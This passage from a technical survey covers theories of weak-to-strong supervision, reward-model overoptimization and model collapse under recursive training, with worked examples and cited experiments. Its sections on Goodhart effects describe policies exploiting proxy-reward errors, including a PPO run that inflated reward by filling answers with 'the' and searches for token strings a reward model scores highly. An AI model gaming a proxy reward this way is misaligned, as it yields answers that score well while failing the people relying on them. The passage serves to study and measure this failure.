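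Neither of these 2026 papers tests its rates on language models. Oliveira and Paquette used simulations. Wu and colleagues used simulated data and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their formula for the student's error matched the measurements well on both. To test the quadratic rate on language models, a team could train the same student separately on the labels of many teachers, subtract the ceiling's error from each result, and plot the student's error against the teacher's on logarithmic axes. If the rate holds, the slope should be about 2. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would also depend on how carefully the team tuned the teachers.

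### Whether human errors are like a weak model's errors

In these models, a student can correct its teacher only if the teacher's errors are difficult for the student to express or slow for it to learn. A small language model may well make such errors, because its features are poor. Human errors may be more regular. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, for instance, a capable model could easily learn that preference. In the straight-line example, a teacher that labelled each input x as 1.5x would have the same error of 0.25 as before, but the student would copy it exactly and have that error too.

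More capable students could be more exposed to this problem. If P_s is an ordinary projection and the teacher stays the same, adding principal features to the student never reduces the part of the teacher's error that it copies. A student whose principal features could express every pattern of labels would copy all of the teacher's error. The students that do well in this theory have features that express the truth and little else. A model that has learned from a lot of human writing probably also has good features for predicting human mistakes.

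Defenders of the analogy can reply that systematic errors aren't always harmful. The curve in the first example is completely systematic, since it depends only on x, yet the student ignores it. Researchers can also vary the errors in experiments. Charikar and colleagues point out that Burns and colleagues compared random and correlated errors at the same teacher accuracy. If the student copies its teacher too closely, the extra loss terms that discourage imitation partly correct this.

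That remedy helps only where the student's own judgement is better than the teacher's. Checking for the danger in advance is also harder with human teachers, because computing the overlap requires the teacher's internal features, which nobody has for a human rater. A developer could instead train a model to imitate the raters and use its features, but the result would be informative only if the model made the same mistakes as the raters for similar reasons.

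## Gaussian and heavy-tailed models of error in the reward

A weak teacher's errors harm a student only if the student can express and learn them. Errors in a proxy reward do harm in a different way. Optimization picks out the answers with the highest scores, and some of these score highly only because the proxy is wrong about them. The proxy is usually a reward model, though in some forms of self-training it is the model's confidence in its own answers. The simplest theory writes

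U = V + X,

where U is an answer's proxy reward, V is its true quality and X is the error. Whether optimizing U also raises V depends on the distribution of the errors and on whether they are related to quality.

### The Gaussian identity

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The variance of U is then 4 + 1 = 5, and its covariance with V is 4. The quantity V − 0.8U has a covariance of 4 − 0.8 · 5 = 0 with U. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so V − 0.8U averages zero whatever the value of U. Therefore

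E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 0.8u.

An answer with a proxy reward of 5 has an expected quality of 4. Researchers call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In this model, more optimization always raises average quality. The best of 100 answers has an average proxy reward of 5.6 and an average quality of 4.5. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 8.6 and 6.9. A noisier proxy makes the gains smaller, but the slope of average quality against proxy reward can't become negative, and it is 0.1 when the error has a standard deviation of 6.

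The model also predicts how quality depends on KL divergence. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). When U is normally distributed with variance 5, this raises its mean by 5/β and gives a KL divergence of 5/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives an average proxy reward of √(10 · KL). Average quality is 0.8 times that, or about 2.5 · √KL, so it never peaks as the divergence grows.

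### The measured curves rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a learned reward is optimized very hard. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

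With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for √KL, the team fitted the gains with

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at 6 nats, for example, the whole gain is gone by 24. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization.

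Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The Gaussian model can explain the term with a but not the one with b, as Gao and colleagues pointed out. They suspected that the decline happens because optimization moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

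*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the paper warns that this may depend on the training settings.

The gold model's rewards are also imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave 0.48 to "A sponge", the answer picked by best-of-10 sampling, and 0.55 to an answer about potholes, picked by best-of-30,000. The curves therefore show how far a proxy can be optimized before its rewards diverge from those of another reward model, and the peak might be different under human judgement.

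### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues didn't measure the divergence of best-of-n from samples. They calculated it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. The given answer is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it can be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) · log u over the selected answers. For these, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

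The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, each with 50% probability, no policy can be more than log 2 (0.69 nats) away from it, however large n is. The formula is much more accurate for long answers, which rarely repeat. The correction can't explain the fall in the gold reward, because it moves the points along the horizontal axis, while the gold reward falls as n itself increases.

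### Explaining the square root

The square-root rise doesn't depend on the error being Gaussian. If true quality is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ, then every policy and every positive number t satisfy

t · (gain in quality) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Setting t = √(2 · KL)/σ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2 · KL). A policy 8 nats from the reference can therefore improve quality by at most four standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) used inequalities of this type to relate gains in reward to KL divergence.

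Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of limited preference data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe with a clean formula. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and in this model it provides no information about any others. The best of m normal draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The gain is therefore at most

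σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), moving further from the reference gains nothing. A hundred times as much data raises this limit by only 4.6 nats.

The experiments tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The theory therefore describes the slow growth well, but the fit barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. It also doesn't test the predicted size of the gain, because each line had two free constants.

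This theory doesn't produce a decline in true quality either. In the team's construction, the proxy is the best estimate of quality that the data allow. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true quality, so stronger optimization can't lower true quality. Quality levels off, whereas it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Errors with heavy tails

Changing the shape of the error distribution is one way to produce a decline. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), as it does under a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

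Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy gives a total probability of c/t to the answers whose proxy reward is above t, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward is higher by at least about c, and the cost is roughly

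(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(U > t)).

Suppose that P(U > t) = t^(−3) and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives these extreme answers 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence close to 10 nats at any high threshold.

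When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while barely diverging from the reference. If quality is light-tailed, such a policy's average quality must be almost the same as the reference's, or worse. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think an ordinary KL penalty would more probably let both the reward and the divergence grow.

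By contrast, if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The Gaussian model is a special case of this result.

Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a rule that accepts any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of accepted answers falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is nearly always due to one extreme error. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed, expected quality rises without limit.

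Best-of-n sampling is less prone to the first problem because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives an upper bound of order (log n)^(1/θ) on the method's reward, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The proxy reward can therefore grow only slowly with n, but quality can still fall back to the average.

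### Tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous because of an outlier.

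Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model could gain much more reward with a much smaller increase in KL divergence.

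To check the theorems, they simulated best-of-n with artificial distributions and n up to 65,536. With normal errors, quality rose over the whole range of n. With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, quality usually peaked at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, quality never rose noticeably.

They also trained Pythia 1B with PPO after adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the reward. Although the KL penalty was adjusted to aim for a small divergence, the proxy reward passed a billion and the answers filled up with "the". This shows that real training can find such policies. But they had added the heavy tail themselves, and they note that clipping the reward, a common precaution, would have prevented the failure.

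### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimization should keep improving the answers. Gao and colleagues observed a decline instead. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear to be light-tailed, so they infer from this decline that the errors probably depend on quality. Their theorem came after Gao and colleagues' observation, so they are explaining a known result.

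When the error depends on an answer's quality, quality can decline as the proxy reward rises, even if every error is normal with mean zero. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1 and an error of standard deviation 1. The rest are bad, with a quality of 0 and an error of standard deviation 2. Among answers with a proxy reward of 2, 67% are good. This falls to 14% at a proxy reward of 4 and to below 0.1% at 6. Bad answers get the highest scores because their errors vary more.

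*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the general pattern for best-of-n when quality has an upper and a lower limit.

| Error | Quality as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | rises to the highest possible level |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | levels off above the average |
| Power-law tails, independent | returns to the average |
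| Normal, with a spread that varies with quality | approaches the quality level where the spread is largest |

In the last case, best-of-n can end up worse than picking an answer at random. They also proved that quality does not fall at any n if the error is independent and log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upward. This strengthens the inference, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes only the limit and does not rule out a temporary decline.

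Independence also means that best-of-n does at least as well as random choice on average for any error distribution, however heavy its tails. Suppose a worse answer wins the selection. If it exchanged errors with a better answer, the better answer would win instead. Both arrangements of the errors are equally likely, so a better answer is always at least as likely to win as a worse one.

Some real reward models break this rule. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. In three of those six, selecting by score did worse than random choice from the start, with losses of 8 to 17 percentage points in correctness. One of the three involved Starling-7B, from the same family as the model whose scores had looked normally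 distributed to Kwa and colleagues. Independent errors, whatever the shape of their tails, can't explain these losses.

Failures this severe were rare. On two sets of mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, four reward models showed no statistically supported decline when they received the question and answer in the usual format. One showed a decline when it received only the answer. This decline did not appear when only the question was removed from the usual format, so the change of format may have caused it.

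### Other explanations for the decline

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open models they examined. Gao and colleagues didn't measure the tails of their reward models, and Kwa and colleagues didn't test whether optimizing the two open models leads to a decline.

Samples may also miss the part of the distribution that matters. If a reward model has normal errors except for a wild error on one answer in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 answers would contain a wild error only 15% of the time, but a draw of 60,000 would contain one 45% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the scores has little effect until n is around 1/δ. No test on a limited number of answers can therefore guarantee that a larger n is safe.

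Light tails and independence together don't rule out a temporary decline in expected quality either. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 2, and the independent error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the other 1%. Both parts are normal, so the error is light-tailed, but it isn't log-concave. Expected quality is 3.9 at a proxy reward of 5 but only 0.6 at a proxy reward of 10, which about one answer in 600 reaches. Expected quality eventually rises again, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies, but it returns to 3.9 only at a proxy reward of about 100. A sample of 16,000 would easily reveal this mixture, but not one in which the large errors were much rarer.

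Faulty optimization could be partly to blame with PPO, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gold reward also declined with best-of-n, which doesn't change the model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute some of DPO's over-optimization to a KL restraint that works only near the reference policy.

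### Whether the shape of the scores gives a warning

If tails determined the outcome, developers could use the distribution of proxy scores to decide how hard to optimize. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do something similar by estimating the tail for each prompt and selecting more cautiously when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they use "heavy tail" for a different property than Kwa and colleagues do. Hsu, Lei and Chen rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum.

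Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where limiting n would help. The same spread can come from excellent answers or from large errors. Comparing the true quality of the top-scoring answers with the average predicted this very well, but the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good a predictor. Both checks require knowing which answers are correct, which is much easier for programs and mathematics than for open-ended conversation.

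## Gaussian and regression models of repeated training on a model's own outputs

Errors can also build up without any reward, when a model trains on text that an earlier model wrote. Each generation learns from a sample of the previous generation's output and usually can't recover what that sample misses. Most theories of this process, known as model collapse, rely on two solvable cases: repeatedly refitting a Gaussian to its own samples, and training each linear regression on labels that the previous one produced.

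### Refitting a Gaussian

Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄. For any sample,

average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)².

The left side is σ² on average, and the last term is σ²/n on average. The fitted variance therefore averages σ² · (n − 1)/n, and after t generations it averages

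σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^t.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99% remains, and with infinite n the variance doesn't shrink. Collapse in this model comes entirely from sampling error, so an analysis that assumed unlimited data would miss it. Several papers derive the speed of collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds a rate of order e^(−k/(4n)) after k generations, so the time to collapse grows in proportion to n.

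With n = 100, half of all runs keep less than about 13% of the variance after 100 generations, but the average is 37% because a few runs keep much more. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the average variance stays constant, but almost every run still collapses because the changes multiply. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance.

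Like small samples, biased sampling can reduce variance. Suppose developers discard the most extreme 10% of each generation's samples. A normal distribution cut off in this way keeps 62% of its variance, so less than 1% of the original variance remains after ten generations, however large n is. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated biased sampling with 10,000 samples per generation, and the variance still collapsed rapidly. With 10,000 unbiased samples per generation, the average loss of variance over ten generations would be 0.1%.

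The Gaussian model also describes rare items poorly. If a phrase makes up 1/n of the text, a sample of n phrases omits it about 37% of the time. A model that copies the sample's proportions will then never produce it again. A phrase expected to appear ten times is missing from only about one in 22,000 samples. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) likewise reports that exact counts capture tail behavior that Gaussian approximations miss.

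### Early experiments and public predictions

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They proved that repeatedly refitting a Gaussian to its own samples with the unbiased variance formula makes its expected squared distance from the original grow without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of this literature, that the growth comes from the mean wandering away from its starting point, not from the vanishing tails.

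Whether the expected distance diverges also depends on the formula used to estimate the variance, a choice that has nothing to do with language models. In one dimension, with the unbiased formula, which divides by n − 1, the mean's expected squared drift after t generations is tσ²/n, which grows without limit. With the maximum-likelihood formula, which divides by n, the steps shrink fast enough to keep the total below σ².

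Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on its own outputs for several generations. Its perplexity on real text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations mostly generated text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also began to output text that it would never have produced. The shrinking Gaussian explains the narrower range of outputs, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to these new outputs.

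Press reports went much further, with *Scientific American* writing in 2023 that even a little AI-generated text in the training data will in time turn "poisonous" for a model. The Gaussian proof can't support this claim about small amounts, because in it every generation after the first trains only on synthetic data, and the measured plateau doesn't look like poisoning either.

Researchers still sometimes state the result as a general law. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) says the loss of variance under full replacement has been proven "inevitable regardless of model capacity", but the Gaussian proof assumes a fixed sample size and infinitely many generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that enlarging the sample in each generation can stop the error from growing. If the variance σ² is known and the sample doubles each time,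 starting from 100, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds σ²/50. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that collapse occurs in the Gaussian and regression models unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data remain in use.

### Replacing or accumulating the data

Keeping the old data changes the outcome completely in linear regression. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, extended an earlier analysis by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. The inputs have d normally distributed coordinates, and the correct label is a linear function w\*·x plus noise with variance σ². The first model fits T examples by least squares, which gives an expected squared error of

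E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

It then labels the same T inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

If each generation's outputs replace the previous data, the second model learns the first model's weights plus a new random error of the same size. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and after n generations the expected error is n · E₁.

If the data accumulate, the nth model learns from n equally large batches, and its weights are the average of what it would have learned from each batch alone. The previous model's weights were already the average over the first n − 1 batches. The new batch gives those same weights plus a new error eₙ, so

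wₙ = ((n − 1) · wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)) / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Each new error counts for only 1/n, and its variance for 1/n². The expected error is therefore

E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which always stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, times E₁.

With 10 coordinates, 1,011 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first-generation error E₁ is 0.01. After ten generations, the error is 0.10 if each generation's data replace the previous data. If the new data are added to the old instead, the error is 0.0155 and can never exceed 0.0164, even though only a tenth of the accumulated labels are real by the tenth generation and that share keeps falling.

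More data accounts for only part of the benefit. If the nth model instead trained on n batches, all from the model just before it, the tenth model's error would be 0.029. The error would then grow with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit.

In the regression model, the inputs are always real and each generation produces only the labels, so it represents labelling rather than writing. It also measures only how far the fitted line is from the truth, so it can't show a loss of variety.

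### Tests on small language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two regimes using TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, as the real data. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch, had it write a dataset as large as the original, and either replaced the old data with the new dataset or added the new dataset to the old data. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

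| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The theory correctly predicts which regime does better in every row. When the team replaced the data with fully synthetic sets enlarged to match the accumulated amount, the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.18, between the other two results, as in the regression.

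Other details don't fit the regression model. In that model, error rises slightly when data accumulate, but the losses fell, probably because the later models trained for more steps on more text. Under replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss rose by about 0.19 per generation up to the fourth generation, then by about 0.09 per generation up to the tenth, when it reached 2.91. The regression error instead grows linearly, although it is a squared error and so not directly comparable to the loss.

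The regression model fails most clearly on the run at temperature 0.3. A low temperature makes a language model choose likely tokens more often. In the regression, less randomness in the labels would slow the growth in the error, but the language model got far worse. The Gaussian model correctly predicts a decline, because sampling a normal distribution at temperature 0.3 multiplies its variance by 0.3, leaving less than 3% of the original variance after three rounds.

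Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in models that generate molecules and faces. With faces, though, the error kept rising slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses appeared less often. They began with an experimental question, then proved their theorem, which they present as an explanation of the measurements. The theorem covers an unlimited number of generations, whereas a quarter of the text in the fourth accumulated dataset was still original.

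### A fixed share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion from almost the same regression. They train one model on a mixture in which a fraction p₂ of the labels is synthetic. These labels follow a different linear function, whose predictions differ from the correct ones by c² in mean square. With plenty of data, the fitted weights settle at the weighted average of the two functions, so they are wrong by p₂ times the difference. When the model has few coordinates relative to its n examples, the error is approximately

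σ²d/n + p₂²c².

The first term disappears as the dataset grows, but the second stays. Even if only 1% of the data is synthetic, the error therefore cannot fall below a certain level, and the paper calls this strong model collapse.

The floor can be very low. With c² = 1, it is 0.0001 when 1% of the data is synthetic, 0.01 at 10%, and 0.25 at 50%. In the example with ten coordinates, ordinary sampling error is larger than 0.0001 until the dataset reaches 100,000 examples. The theorem establishes that a floor exists, but how much the floor matters in practice depends on c², which nobody knows for the synthetic text on the internet.

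The two regression results are compatible. With accumulation, ten times as much data leaves the error at 0.0155, whereas ten times as much real data would have reduced it from 0.01 to 0.001. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded. By the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*, it is collapse because more data no longer helps. The theories also hold different things fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the quality of the synthetic labels constant as the dataset grows. If the model that writes the labels also learns from more and more real data, c² shrinks and so does the error floor.

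Their test on language models was less conclusive than the theorem. They mixed children's stories with imitations by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and trained new models on the mixtures. Synthetic text delayed the improvement from additional data. The team expected a plateau but didn't observe one. Simple networks that classified handwritten digits did reach a plateau.

The floor also depends on how training uses the data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies models that see each example once. Mixing real and synthetic data also produces strong collapse in this setting, but a simple two-stage training procedure avoids it.

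### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked whether accumulating data also prevents collapse beyond regression. They studied families of distributions fitted by maximum likelihood, with n new samples added in each generation. If small changes in the parameters always cause small, smooth changes in the distribution, then with high probability the error in the parameters stays of order 1/√n after any number of generations T, provided that n is larger than a power of log T.

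Without smoothness, accumulation can fail immediately. In one of the paper's examples, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α that should be zero, and a positive α moves a little probability to the range between 2 and 3. Part of this probability sits in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as α grows.

1. The first model learns from real data. It sets α to about 1/(2n), because the largest sample falls slightly short of 1. This is an excellent fit.
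2. It then writes n new samples. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls between 2 and 3.
3. The second model can make that stray sample enormously likely by placing the spike on it, which requires a large α. The best fit to the combined data is now far from the truth, although half of the data is real.

This example requires a different family of distributions for each n. A more complicated example uses a single family for every n. In that case, the number of generations until collapse can grow as slowly as log log n.

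Barzilai and Shamir describe these constructions as artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. Their examples refute the general claim that accumulation prevents collapse whenever a method can learn from real data, but they aren't evidence that language models behave this way. The positive theorem assumes that each model samples exactly from its learned distribution, so it doesn't cover sampling at low temperatures.

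On the internet, models also learn from each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network of models and data sources, and proves results for regression and similar methods. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a sound source. Errors stay under control when every model in the chain is connected, directly or indirectly, to a stable source such as natural data. The experiments used simulations and image classifiers, not language models.

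### Weighing studies by their realism

Because results conflicted, Schaeffer and colleagues asked which studies resemble the way companies train large models. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some require the error on real data to rise, but differ on whether any rise counts or whether it must be catastrophic or without limit. Others concern lost variance, lost tails, merged or missing categories, invented content, or a change in how fast models improve with data. One image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse.

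Schaeffer and colleagues then listed five conditions that they consider realistic for pretraining:

- computing power increases;
- datasets grow;
- data quality improves;
- synthetic data accumulate alongside real data;
- the share of real data falls.

They gave more weight to studies that met these conditions, using judgement rather than a formula. They gave little weight to studies in which all data is deleted after each generation, because the data on the internet remains there after a model is trained.

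They concluded that the error of future models will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they think synthetic data may change how performance scales with data. In a model that copies the proportions of its sample, the expected time to total collapse, when only one outcome remains, is proportional to the amount of data times the entropy of the original distribution. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare phrases can disappear much sooner, as the 37% figure shows.

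The authors list several objections to their own argument. Their conditions may be wrong or may change, and too much caution may do little harm compared with an internet full of poor text. Barzilai and Shamir reply that accumulation is safe only under further assumptions. Two of the four authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also helped to write *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, one of the studies that fares best in the audit. That overlap matters, but the argument against deleting all data is strong regardless of who makes it.

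The audit covers pretraining and has little bearing on self-training after it. When a developer fine-tunes a model on its latest answers and then discards them, each round's data replace the last, as the studies criticized as unrealistic assume. The datasets are also small, often with a single answer per question. The results for replacement are therefore more relevant to this kind of self-training, although it usually runs for only a few rounds.

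### Why exact samples should change nothing

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied a loop of this kind. Their theory uses the same fact as the result about SPIN, that the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero. It does not require a Gaussian model.

Suppose that a model gives answer A a probability of 96% and answer B 4%. Training on A raises A's logit in proportion to 0.04, and training on B lowers it in proportion to 0.96. The average push is

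0.96 · 0.04 − 0.04 · 0.96 = 0.

Training on exact samples should therefore cause no systematic drift, whatever the network. The usual training loop causes drift in two ways. First, developers often use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 95%. Because A alone reaches that threshold, the sampler always picks it, and every step makes A more likely. Second, developers train on each answer more than once. After one pass, the model has already moved towards its sampled answers, so they are no longer a fair sample from it, and a second pass pushes it further in the same direction.

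This is consistent with the shrinking Gaussian, where the expected gradient is also zero at the parameters that produced the sample. But the maximum-likelihood fit moves from those parameters to match the sample as closely as possible, much as a model would after endless passes over the same data, so it reproduces the sampling error.

The team had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, for five rounds. They tracked entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each token and is zero when the model is certain.

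| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (usual loop) | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

In the usual loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats between the first set of answers and the fifth. With exact sampling and one pass, it stayed flat, at 0.292 and 0.296. The run on half the answers took as many steps as the single pass but lost about twice as much entropy per round, so repetition reduces entropy by more than the number of steps explains. The flat result matches the theory's prediction of no systematic drift, although it comes from one seed. The theory doesn't predict how much a second pass or top-p sampling should reduce entropy. The study began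 as a test of a different hypothesis, that confidence becomes unreliable before accuracy falls, so the team hadn't chosen this explanation for the sharpening in advance.

In the flat run, the model's confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still fell by about 7 percentage points relative to its accuracy. The argument concerns only the average step, and Sumit and colleagues note that finite samples, the optimizer and the restricted set of trainable weights all add noise. Over many rounds, small random steps can also move a model away from its starting point, just as they move the mean of the Gaussian.

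Under the usual loop, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3% before training to 56.7% after five rounds. But the model's confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Real data had a side effect that the regression doesn't predict. Replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers increased entropy by 31% per round and left the model underconfident by 19 percentage points. Reference answers aren't samples from the model, so their average gradient isn't zero, and they pull the model towards a different distribution.

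### Which parts of language disappear

A longer test suggests that a single training pass isn't enough to keep a model stable when sampling is biased. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) repeatedly trained five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters on their own outputs. In each generation, each model wrote 3,000 texts using top-p sampling and a temperature of 0.9, then trained on them once. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1 over ten rounds, so its output became much more predictable. Liu didn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule, but the zero-gradient argument would lead us to expect such a fall with truncated samples.

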